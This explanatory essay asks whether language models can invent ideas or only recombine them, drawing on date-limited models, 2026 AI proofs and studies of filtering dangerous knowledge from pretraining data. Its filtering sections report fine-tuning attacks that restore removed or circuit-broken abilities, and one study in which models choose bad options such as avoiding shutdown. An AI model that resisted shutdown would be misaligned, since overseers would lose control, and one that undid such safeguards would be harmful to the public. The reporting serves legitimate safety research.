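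GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into many separate, independent pulses. This is close to the idea of a packet, but without a link between energy and frequency, it can't be used to predict the speed of the electrons. The idea may not have been new either. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses, and a model trained on physics from that decade could well have extended his idea to light. Most of the model's other attempts failed. 张 describes it as imitating the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

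Hla also described Einstein's box thought experiment to the model, using a lift in place of the box. This is a large hint, because Einstein drew the equivalence principle from that scene. Even a good answer would show only that the model could interpret the scene once somebody else had thought of it.

A sibling model, *GPT-1905*, is the same size as GPT-1900. Its training text covers Planck's early work on energy and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or packets of light. If GPT-1905 could explain the photoelectric effect and GPT-1900 could not, Planck's work would probably be what GPT-1900 lacked, and the explanation would look like recombination.

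Two groups have built models whose training text stops at 1913. Economic historians trained Ranke-4B, a family of models whose earliest cutoff is that year. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They compared it with other models on school science and history, but did not ask it for new physics.

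| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Easier school science | Harder school science | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

The science scores are for the models before fine-tuning, and the history scores are for fine-tuned versions. The science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder questions for schoolchildren. A model at that level would have failed to find general relativity even if language models can make discoveries.

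The scores understate the old models' ability a little, because the tests use modern English. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, for example by replacing cookies with biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but remained well ahead.

### Later text, bad scans and small models

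A success would not show discovery if the answer had leaked into the training text. Later text can get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or through wrong dates in library records. An earlier version of talkie could name the American president of 1936 and some of his laws, and the present version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The standard version of GPT-1900 was also trained on some later text, so its developer made a stricter version.

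Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date series. A journal's catalogue date can be the year of its first volume, so later volumes pass the filter. This kind of leak is bad for the Einstein test because physicists published relativity and quantum theory in journals that had started long before.

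Leakage is hard to measure. Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events and had another model grade the answers. TypewriterLM gave a correct date and explanation for only 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This is weak evidence against leakage, because it managed only 6.2% for events before the cutoff, which its books presumably covered. If text about one later event in 50 had leaked in, and the model did equally badly on those events, it would still have scored about 0.1%. Better models will reproduce more of whatever has leaked.

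Researchers also measure a model's surprise at descriptions of events, meaning how low a probability it assigns to the text. talkie's surprise rises for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840 (2026)*, which describes a model of classical Chinese, notes that such a rise does not prove that a cutoff held. The paper reports the same rise, 1.09 on its measure, on year-by-year chronicles compiled after 1840, in a model whose training collection included the test text.

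Modern text can also influence a date-limited model after pretraining. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold conversations with it. After this kind of training, an earlier version of talkie answered in the bulleted style of the modern web. Luo and colleagues more strictly limited answers to words from a passage of old text and a short list of common words.

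The old text also has to be transcribed from paper, and ordinary scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, training on the software's output was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

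The failures so far are weak evidence, mainly because the models were trained at a small scale. The 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model needed about a trillion tokens before it began to compare the areas of countries, and talkie, which is the same size, had only about a quarter of that text. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as able as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text, and there may never be enough to train a frontier-sized model in the ordinary way. A fair version of Hassabis's test may therefore have to wait for methods that learn more from less text.

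### Can a language model propose new axioms?

Tom Zahavy thinks a larger model would fail too. He divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. For example, unsupported objects fall and this apple is unsupported, so it will fall. Induction infers the rule from many cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it rained. Zahavy accepts that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but he says they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces new axioms.

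General relativity is his only detailed case, and he chose it because induction seems unable to explain it. In Newton's theory, gravity pulls on an object with force m_g·g, where m_g is its gravitational mass, and the object accelerates according to m_i·a, where m_i is its inertial mass. Setting the two equal gives

a = (m_g / m_i) · g

If inertial and gravitational mass are equal, everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed the equality to about one part in a billion, and physicists attributed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce in Newton's theory. Einstein explained the equality, which was a coincidence in Newton's theory, by proposing that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.

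Deduction cannot supply that step either, since it needs premises. Zahavy thinks that Einstein made it by imagining how it would feel to fall, and that a model trained on words has no such experience. He proposes training AI in simulated worlds where it can act, for instance by cutting the lift's cable and watching what happens.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might also find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy also allows that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light. In his view, the only step it could not take is choosing the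 axioms that resolve such a conflict.

This narrower claim is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that supports it. The point about prediction errors concerns training. If a trained model can detect a contradiction between two theories, that contradiction is a reason to look for a new one, whether or not the model's training loss was low. The appeal to bodily experience is weaker still. Einstein said that words played no role in his thinking, but the elements of his thought experiment, such as falling people, closed boxes and the equal fall of all bodies, were all in print. Zahavy explains the lift to his readers in a few sentences. A model would need some way to single out that scene as important, and nobody has shown that this requires a body.

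MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the general question as whether AI has yet moved from good predictions to models of the world. The evidence is mixed. In one of Dong Zhang's invented worlds, GPT-5.5 found the unfamiliar law of motion in every trial, though Zhang had chosen the observations for it. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues tested a model trained on the orbits of simulated planets. According to Zhang, they hoped it would recover Newton's law of gravitation, but it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. Their model was small and specialized, so its failure is weak evidence about a language model that has read physics, but it is better evidence against Zahavy's claim that induction is a solved problem.

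Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He says that mathematics also needs the leap, but that the experience behind it might come from abstract structures rather than the physical world. This exemption matters because almost all the impressive discoveries by language models so far are in mathematics. *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, contrasts Zahavy's paper, which Google DeepMind presented at a conference in July 2026, with language models' results in mathematics. That same summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a roughly 50-year-old problem about networks, in three pages. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped a mathematician find a short counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture.

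There is less evidence from physics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity among the results AI helped to produce in November. If the framework turns out to be right, it could be the counterexample Zahavy's critics need. But nothing like Lean can confirm a physical theory, and a candidate framework is still far from a new law supported by experiments.

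### Known and new ideas in the proofs of 2026

Open problems avoid the trouble with old scans, since no document contains the solution. A model's proof may still be close to what people had already written, and experts have to compare it with the earlier literature to judge how close.

The unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved in May, is a good example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. Since 5² = 3² + 4² = 5² + 0², a point in a large grid has 12 others at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight reached by moving 3 one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives about 6n unit pairs among n points, ignoring the edges. Larger grids allow distances that occur in more ways, so the count grows slightly faster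 than n, though more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1.

Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, every large enough set of n points in the plane has at most n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. The model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, arbitrarily large sets exceed that bound.

张 reports that Mullainathan calls this a genuine conceptual advance. In his account, the model introduced some new abstractions on a small scale and combined them with ideas already in the mathematical literature, rather than relying on brute force. He does not think it resembles Einstein's leap. If the model made a few of the pieces it recombined, as he describes, this suggests that the line between recombination and invention is blurred even within one proof.

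The Unique Games Conjecture is stronger evidence of a new idea. It concerns systems of constraints in which the value of one variable fixes the value of another, such as x − y = 2, where the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then return to 0. If all the constraints can hold at once, you can find a solution easily by choosing a value for one variable, using the constraints to work out the others, and trying another starting value if that fails. This method can break down when even a few constraints have to fail, because following one of them can make all the later values wrong. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values for each variable, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where nearly all the constraints can hold from systems where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems, many of which have no known fast method.

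A proof of such a statement needs a construction that turns any problem from a known hard class into a system of constraints, so that the answer for the system gives the answer to the original problem. Computer scientists had used such constructions since the 1990s. By 2018 they had proved a weaker version of the statement, in which half of the constraints can hold instead of nearly all. So the goal, the general form of the argument and a substantial partial result were in print before OpenAI released its proof on October 6, 2026.

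Aaronson's October 2026 essay *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. She is well placed to recognise a known idea in a new form, so her judgement is about as strong as expert testimony gets. It rules out the view that models only assemble published techniques, at least if a whole construction counts as a technique. It does not show that the model worked from first principles, because a new construction still has parts, and the model had been trained on decades of work on how to build such constructions.

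Other results are less clear. OpenAI's models later proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to October 18 and its Lean version to the next day. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. 爱范儿 recounts that Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl needed 127 pages to settle the three-dimensional case in 2025. These consequences make the theorem very powerful, but they are a poor guide to how novel its proof is, and mathematicians had known for decades that they would follow from local smoothing.

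The length of a proof is not a reliable guide to whether it contains a new idea. A three-page argument that specialists missed for half a century could be a combination of known steps that nobody happened to try, or it could contain one new idea, since new ideas can be short.

It is hard to divide the credit for November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis between the model and the people who guided it. Levent Alpöge worked with the models for months, and Gary Marcus had heard of no new technique in the proof. VentureBeat says that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the November results as a whole. If the strategy came from a person, the proof is evidence that models can carry out very long arguments, but much weaker evidence that they can conceive them. By contrast, James Maynard thought the August result on prime numbers had needed a real new idea. That result,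 which few people outside mathematics noticed, may therefore be more informative about the origin of ideas than the Riemann proof, the most famous result of the year.

### Elliptic curves and a known technique

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows what AI can do with a clearly borrowed method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. The point (3, 5) is on this curve, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), another solution in fractions. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions from one starting point. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate the rest, leaving aside a finite number of special points. This curve has rank 1.

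Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November article in Quanta Magazine, explains that the searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The new curves are real discoveries that no text contained, but the central idea was 20 years old, so a new result is not enough to show that the method is new. The AI systems applied a human idea more thoroughly on this problem, while a model seems to have supplied the main idea itself on the Unique Games Conjecture.

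### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but can do so by reading some definitions rather than millions of lines of argument. Once the match is confirmed, the proof is correct regardless of the reputation of the model or its developer.

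The same check does not show how the proof arose. Lean will accept x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) whether the person who wrote it remembered the identity, tried several factors, or worked it out from the rules of multiplication, and the finished file can be identical in each case. For a long proof, the file does show which earlier theorems the argument depends on, so a mathematician can separate the steps that cite known results from the ones that had to be built. But a familiar theorem can be used in a surprising way, and a formal proof contains no record of why the model thought of using it.

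A finished proof also contains no record of the failed attempts. If a model produces 10,000 attempts and a checker keeps the one that works, the result is just as true as if the model had succeeded on its first attempt, but it is weaker evidence that the model could tell a promising idea from a bad one. A developer could help settle this by publishing the number of attempts, the prompts, any hints from people and the original chains of thought. The chains of thought would need the kind of testing described in the previous section, since the written steps may not be the ones that led to the result.

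### What would count as going beyond recombination

Every proof recombines pieces as small as Hilbert's, so the question makes sense only for larger pieces. A reasonable standard is that the model introduces a concept or technique that experts cannot break down into published ones until someone shows them how. Hindsight makes this hard to judge. For example, after Einstein, the equivalence principle looks like a short step from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate.

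One sign that a concept is new is that other people start to use it on problems it was not designed for. The construction for unique games is only two months old, so it is too early to judge it by that standard. Another sign is that the model finds the question as well as the answer, though this concerns a different ability, since a mathematician can have a new idea while proving someone else's conjecture. The models worked on conjectures that Erdős, Khot and Riemann had already posed, whereas Einstein had no conjecture to work towards.

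Date-limited models could provide a cleaner test, and their cutoffs need not be as early as 1911. Text from the last few decades is plentiful, and much of it has never been on paper, so bad scans are mostly not a problem. Luo and colleagues mention that finance researchers have already trained families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, though the largest has only 4 billion parameters. Someone could train a much larger model on text that ends in 2005 and ask it for elliptic curves of high rank. The organisers would still have to check for leakage, and to fix the prompts and the number of attempts in advance. If the model arrived at the technique that Elkies found a year after the cutoff, that would be better evidence of where its ideas come from than a curve of rank 33 would be.

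## Removing dangerous text before training

Data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject from the training data, much as a date limit excludes text written after a cutoff. Developers do this so that the model can give little help to someone who wants to misuse the subject, but it also tests how much the model's ability depends on text about that subject.

The usual alternative to filtering is to restrict a model after pretraining. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, or they try to erase what it has learned by adjusting its weights, which researchers call unlearning. Both methods are weak for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually restore the ability. The effect of filtering could last longer, since the model would never have learned the material.

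### A model that had not read the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion were higher-quality and more specialised. The researchers varied how much text related to biological threats they removed from the training data.

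The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look, so they stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier trained to distinguish worrying documents from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

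In the stronger version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of the specialised ones. In the weaker version, they filtered the general text in the same way but used both the word list and the classifier on the specialised text, removing 4.96% of it. Even the weaker version therefore relied on the crude word list alone for ten-elevenths of the training run, and both versions removed a lot of harmless science.

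The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge related to dangerous topics. A model can score well on such questions without that knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that presented each option separately, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

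On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores for general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Those articles cannot teach the missing biology, so the circuit-broken models must have retained that knowledge,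 which the filtered models apparently lacked.

The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Finding an answer in a paragraph is easy, and someone who already has the paragraph gains little from a model that repeats it. Still, the result fits the recombination account, because filtering removed some of the pieces but not the ability to use them.

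### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is imprecise. An article about growing vegetables indoors may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a filter for medical text has to either remove the whole article or leave that sentence in. Even short fragments can affect what a model learns. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on English documents, a few of which quoted a phrase or two of French, and the model learned some basic French from them.

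Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens from the training text. Models small enough to train many times cannot do anything dangerous, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. A classifier used the text on both sides of each token to judge whether it was medical, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. The other version, which worked better, also hid those tokens from the model by replacing them with a blank marker.

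The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as a compute slowdown. They first plotted the medical loss of unfiltered models, meaning how badly they predicted medical text, against the computation used to train them. For each filtered model, they then found the point on this curve with the same loss:

slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

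For the largest model, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. If training this model took 7,000 hours, token filtering would leave it predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained for one hour, while document filtering would leave it equivalent to one trained for 233 hours. The slowdown can also be expressed as a difference in model size. The amount of training text was proportional to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of that number. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 84 times fewer parameters, or about 21 million. The document-filtered model is equivalent to one with about 330 million.

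The ratio makes the difference in loss look larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If ten times the computation lowered the loss by 10%, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 50% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean one about 17% higher. The largest model took only about 870 times as much computation as the smallest, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the curve beyond the models in the study. The exam results are easier to interpret. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

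The slowdown grew with model size. One might have expected the opposite, since a larger model should be better at working out medicine from the biology and chemistry that remain. At these sizes, however, larger models gained more from reading medical text than from any such inference. (The slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model, so it can grow even while the filtered models slowly improve.)

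Filtering also did not make the models harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse medical questions, the models that had seen blank markers refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, because they only had to recognise unfamiliar material. They did not refuse many more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

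### How quickly the ability comes back

How much fine-tuning a filter withstands depends heavily on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For the largest model, this took about 100,000 tokens, compared with 300 million in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. These figures are compatible because a model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and phrasing, but to answer a question about a particular fact, it has to know that fact.

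Glarou and Jaggi made recovery harder by also training against the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reverse step on medical documents, which made the model less likely to produce such text. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover, 20 times as many as without these steps, and did only slightly worse in other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had less success adding documents full of false biology to the training text. This often raised scores on the test, perhaps because even false biology familiarises a model with the subject's terms.

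Protein models provide a test outside ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing ones, much as other models learn to predict words. Biologists use these models to study and design proteins, and developers usually release the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

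Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely affected other tasks. The effect again grew with model size. One task was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. For viral proteins, the correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 between the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those groups and not at others. The models seem to depend on having seen close relatives of a protein, because more of their ability should have survived if they had learned general laws of how proteins work. This is closer to retrieval than what most of the evidence suggests about language models.

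Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The cost of computing is therefore no obstacle, and a filter works only as long as the attacker lacks the removed material. Most protein sequences are in public databases, but good text on a specialised subject can be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are only a harmless substitute for dangerous material.

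### When the labels are wrong

Filters can miss dangerous text and remove harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that to catch 98% of the target documents, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier had to flag so many others that only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. A stricter threshold would remove less harmless science but miss more of the target documents.

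Shilov and colleagues train the model on all the text but confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network they can delete. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labelled as being about that subject, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on a document labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. On unlabelled documents, the whole network is active and can change. After training, the researchers delete the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

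The method tolerates missing labels because once the labelled documents have specialised the reserved part in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject mostly change the same part. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text had therefore leaked into the rest of the network, whereas an ordinary filter would have let all of it through.

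They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model resisted fine-tuning as well as a strictly filtered one did, but needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the method by adding a separate removable module for each of several subjects, so a developer can train one model and switch on a module only for approved users. When the training text was completely labeled, this approach closely matched filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

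When half the labels were missing, the modules did better than filtering. Roland and colleagues measured how much of its training an ordinary model needed to predict the removed subject equally well. The figure was 60% for modules and 85% for filtering, where lower is better. Both figures are well above zero because much of what helps a model predict a specialised paper is ordinary English and general science, which it learns from other text. The researchers also warn that perhaps no method can separate a harmful ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

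### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has a worse record with toxic language. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better against precise knowledge than against tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model trained on none of them cannot state it. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, requires no precise information, so a model can acquire it from almost anything. Some examples of bad behaviour may even help the model learn what to avoid.

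This is a hypothesis to explain results from different experiments, but other evidence supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

The distinction is not absolute, however. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used filtering to target a tendency in models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed most discussion of AI from the training text, including stories about evil machines, then asked the models what they would do as an AI assistant. Each question offered a responsible option and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers also trained models on the full text with about 1% artificial documents added, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in situations taken from some of the questions.

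| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, situations in the artificial documents | Bad option chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

So filtering did affect the tendency, but adding good examples affected it much more. Filtering out a fact leaves the model without it, but a model trained without text about AI still has to behave in some way, and it will base its behaviour on other text. The 45% is also weak evidence of a bad tendency, since choosing at random gives 50%, while the 9% is a clear preference against the bad option. Part of that preference survived further training, and the model with good examples still chose the bad option much less often than the unfiltered one.

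### Facts and skills

Most of these tests measure whether a model can state facts or predict text about a subject, but the dispute over reasoning is about whether a model can carry out a procedure or devise one. Rathi and Radford similarly complain that research on removing abilities mostly tests knowledge. They also admit that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, while some text that makes a model better at medicine may not mention it. Likewise, a filter for slope problems could delete every exercise and every page with the word "slope" and still leave thousands of programs that divide one difference by another.

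The text that a filter leaves in may also be more useful than the text it removes. In a pilot study, Wu and colleagues gave reasoning models one of two kinds of help with a problem. Definitions, formulas and theorems helped, but solution strategies and ways of checking the work generally helped more. Such strategies are rarely specific to one subject, so a filter aimed at a subject will miss most of them.

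Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, come closest to filling this gap because they withheld skills, including getting out of check in chess. When a player's king is under attack, the only legal moves are to move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without any checks, then showed them positions with a check.

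The models had learned a good deal of the skill anyway. They ranked the human's move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on all games. This mostly shows that they could recognise a good move. A harder test compared the same two moves in a pair of positions, where one move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The largest model ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with 93 to 97% for models trained on all games.

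Much of this ability seems to come from the related rule that a player may not expose the king to attack, even when not in check. Ordinary games are therefore full of examples of keeping the king safe. In a separate experiment, Marosi and Antal stopped training a model on positions where this rule mattered, and their estimate of what the other text contributed to the withheld skill fell by 63%. The skill came partly from recombining related examples, even though the filter had removed every direct one.

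The models had not derived the general principle, though. When the researchers trained a model on replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked, its probability of making a legal move in new knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. A model that had understood that the king must be safe at the end of the turn should have improved at both. Some skills also hardly developed without direct examples. A model of the text notation that chemists use for molecules almost never wrote the symbol that closes a ring when the researchers withheld training on that symbol.

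After the missing examples were added back, the models learned quickly. The most advanced chess models reached a set level with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3 to 8% counting a warm-up period without the new examples. An arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn as the real one, so the other games had prepared the models for this skill in particular. Models that had become better at the rest of the game needed less data.

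The same happened with a practical skill. Marosi and Antal filtered 97% of the text on Rust, a programming language, out of the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the Rust programs the model wrote, 18% compiled (could be translated into a form a computer can run), compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of the original run, the figures were 37% and 41%. The model had presumably learned most of what programming requires from other languages and needed only the particulars of Rust.

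These skills are narrow, and the remaining text was unusually close to them, since a chess model is trained only on chess. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless, filtered text. A direct test would give models trained on filtered and unfiltered text a harmless task with many steps, include all the necessary facts in the prompt, and compare how well the models plan and carry it out. *Deep Ignorance* supplied the facts but asked only for an answer already stated in the prompt.

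## How far misuse depends on what the model has read

The case for filtering training data rests on an argument about misuse:

1. A person who wants to cause serious harm needs procedures that they do not have.
2. Models learn procedures from their training text.
3. A model can adapt those procedures and join them together for a user who could not do so alone.
4. Exposure to the relevant procedures in pretraining therefore raises the risk of misuse.

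The experiments on slopes, equations and arithmetic support the second premise well. The first is true but incomplete, because many projects also require materials, equipment and practical skill, and a better procedure is little help to someone who lacks them. Researchers can test the third by giving some people a model and others only the internet.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a model cannot get the procedures another way if it did not read them in training. It might rebuild them from related text or read them when it answers.

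### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A developer who deletes every statement of a fact may leave indirect evidence of it in thousands of other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless facts to test whether a model can put such evidence together. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between Paris, which the documents called only "City 50337", and well-known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. One distance puts the city on a circle around Sydney, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third usually decides between them.

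The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, added random errors to the distances, and trained the model on five hidden cities at once, with about 5,000 examples of each. When they asked which city a label stood for, without letting the model write out any steps, it named the right one 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. A model that had not trained on the examples essentially failed when given up to 200 of them in its prompt. The inference therefore seems to have happened during training rather than when the model answered.

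However, only the city's label was new. GPT-3.5 had read a great deal about Paris, so it could match the hints to a place it already knew, whereas a filter is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Another task comes closer to filling a real gap. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, the model could define many of them, including x + 883, which it had probably seldom seen before. It had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add. In this task, the model worked out a particular rule of a familiar kind, much as it might rebuild a missing method from similar ones.

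GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Even so, they thought models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences where safety was at stake, because the missing facts would be more complex and the hints would be scattered among irrelevant documents. The filtering experiments so far support this view. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on plenty of ordinary biology, yet scored no better than chance on one version of the test. Those models were small, though, and a frontier model might infer more from the same hints.

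Later studies found other inferences of this kind. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to choose the risky option every time. Some of them could then report that they were risky, which no training example had stated. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o connected facts from an earlier round of training to new examples, while a smaller model failed. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act in general as if it lived in that century. In these cases the model inferred a character or a habit, which is very different from inferring a procedure with many steps that all have to be right.

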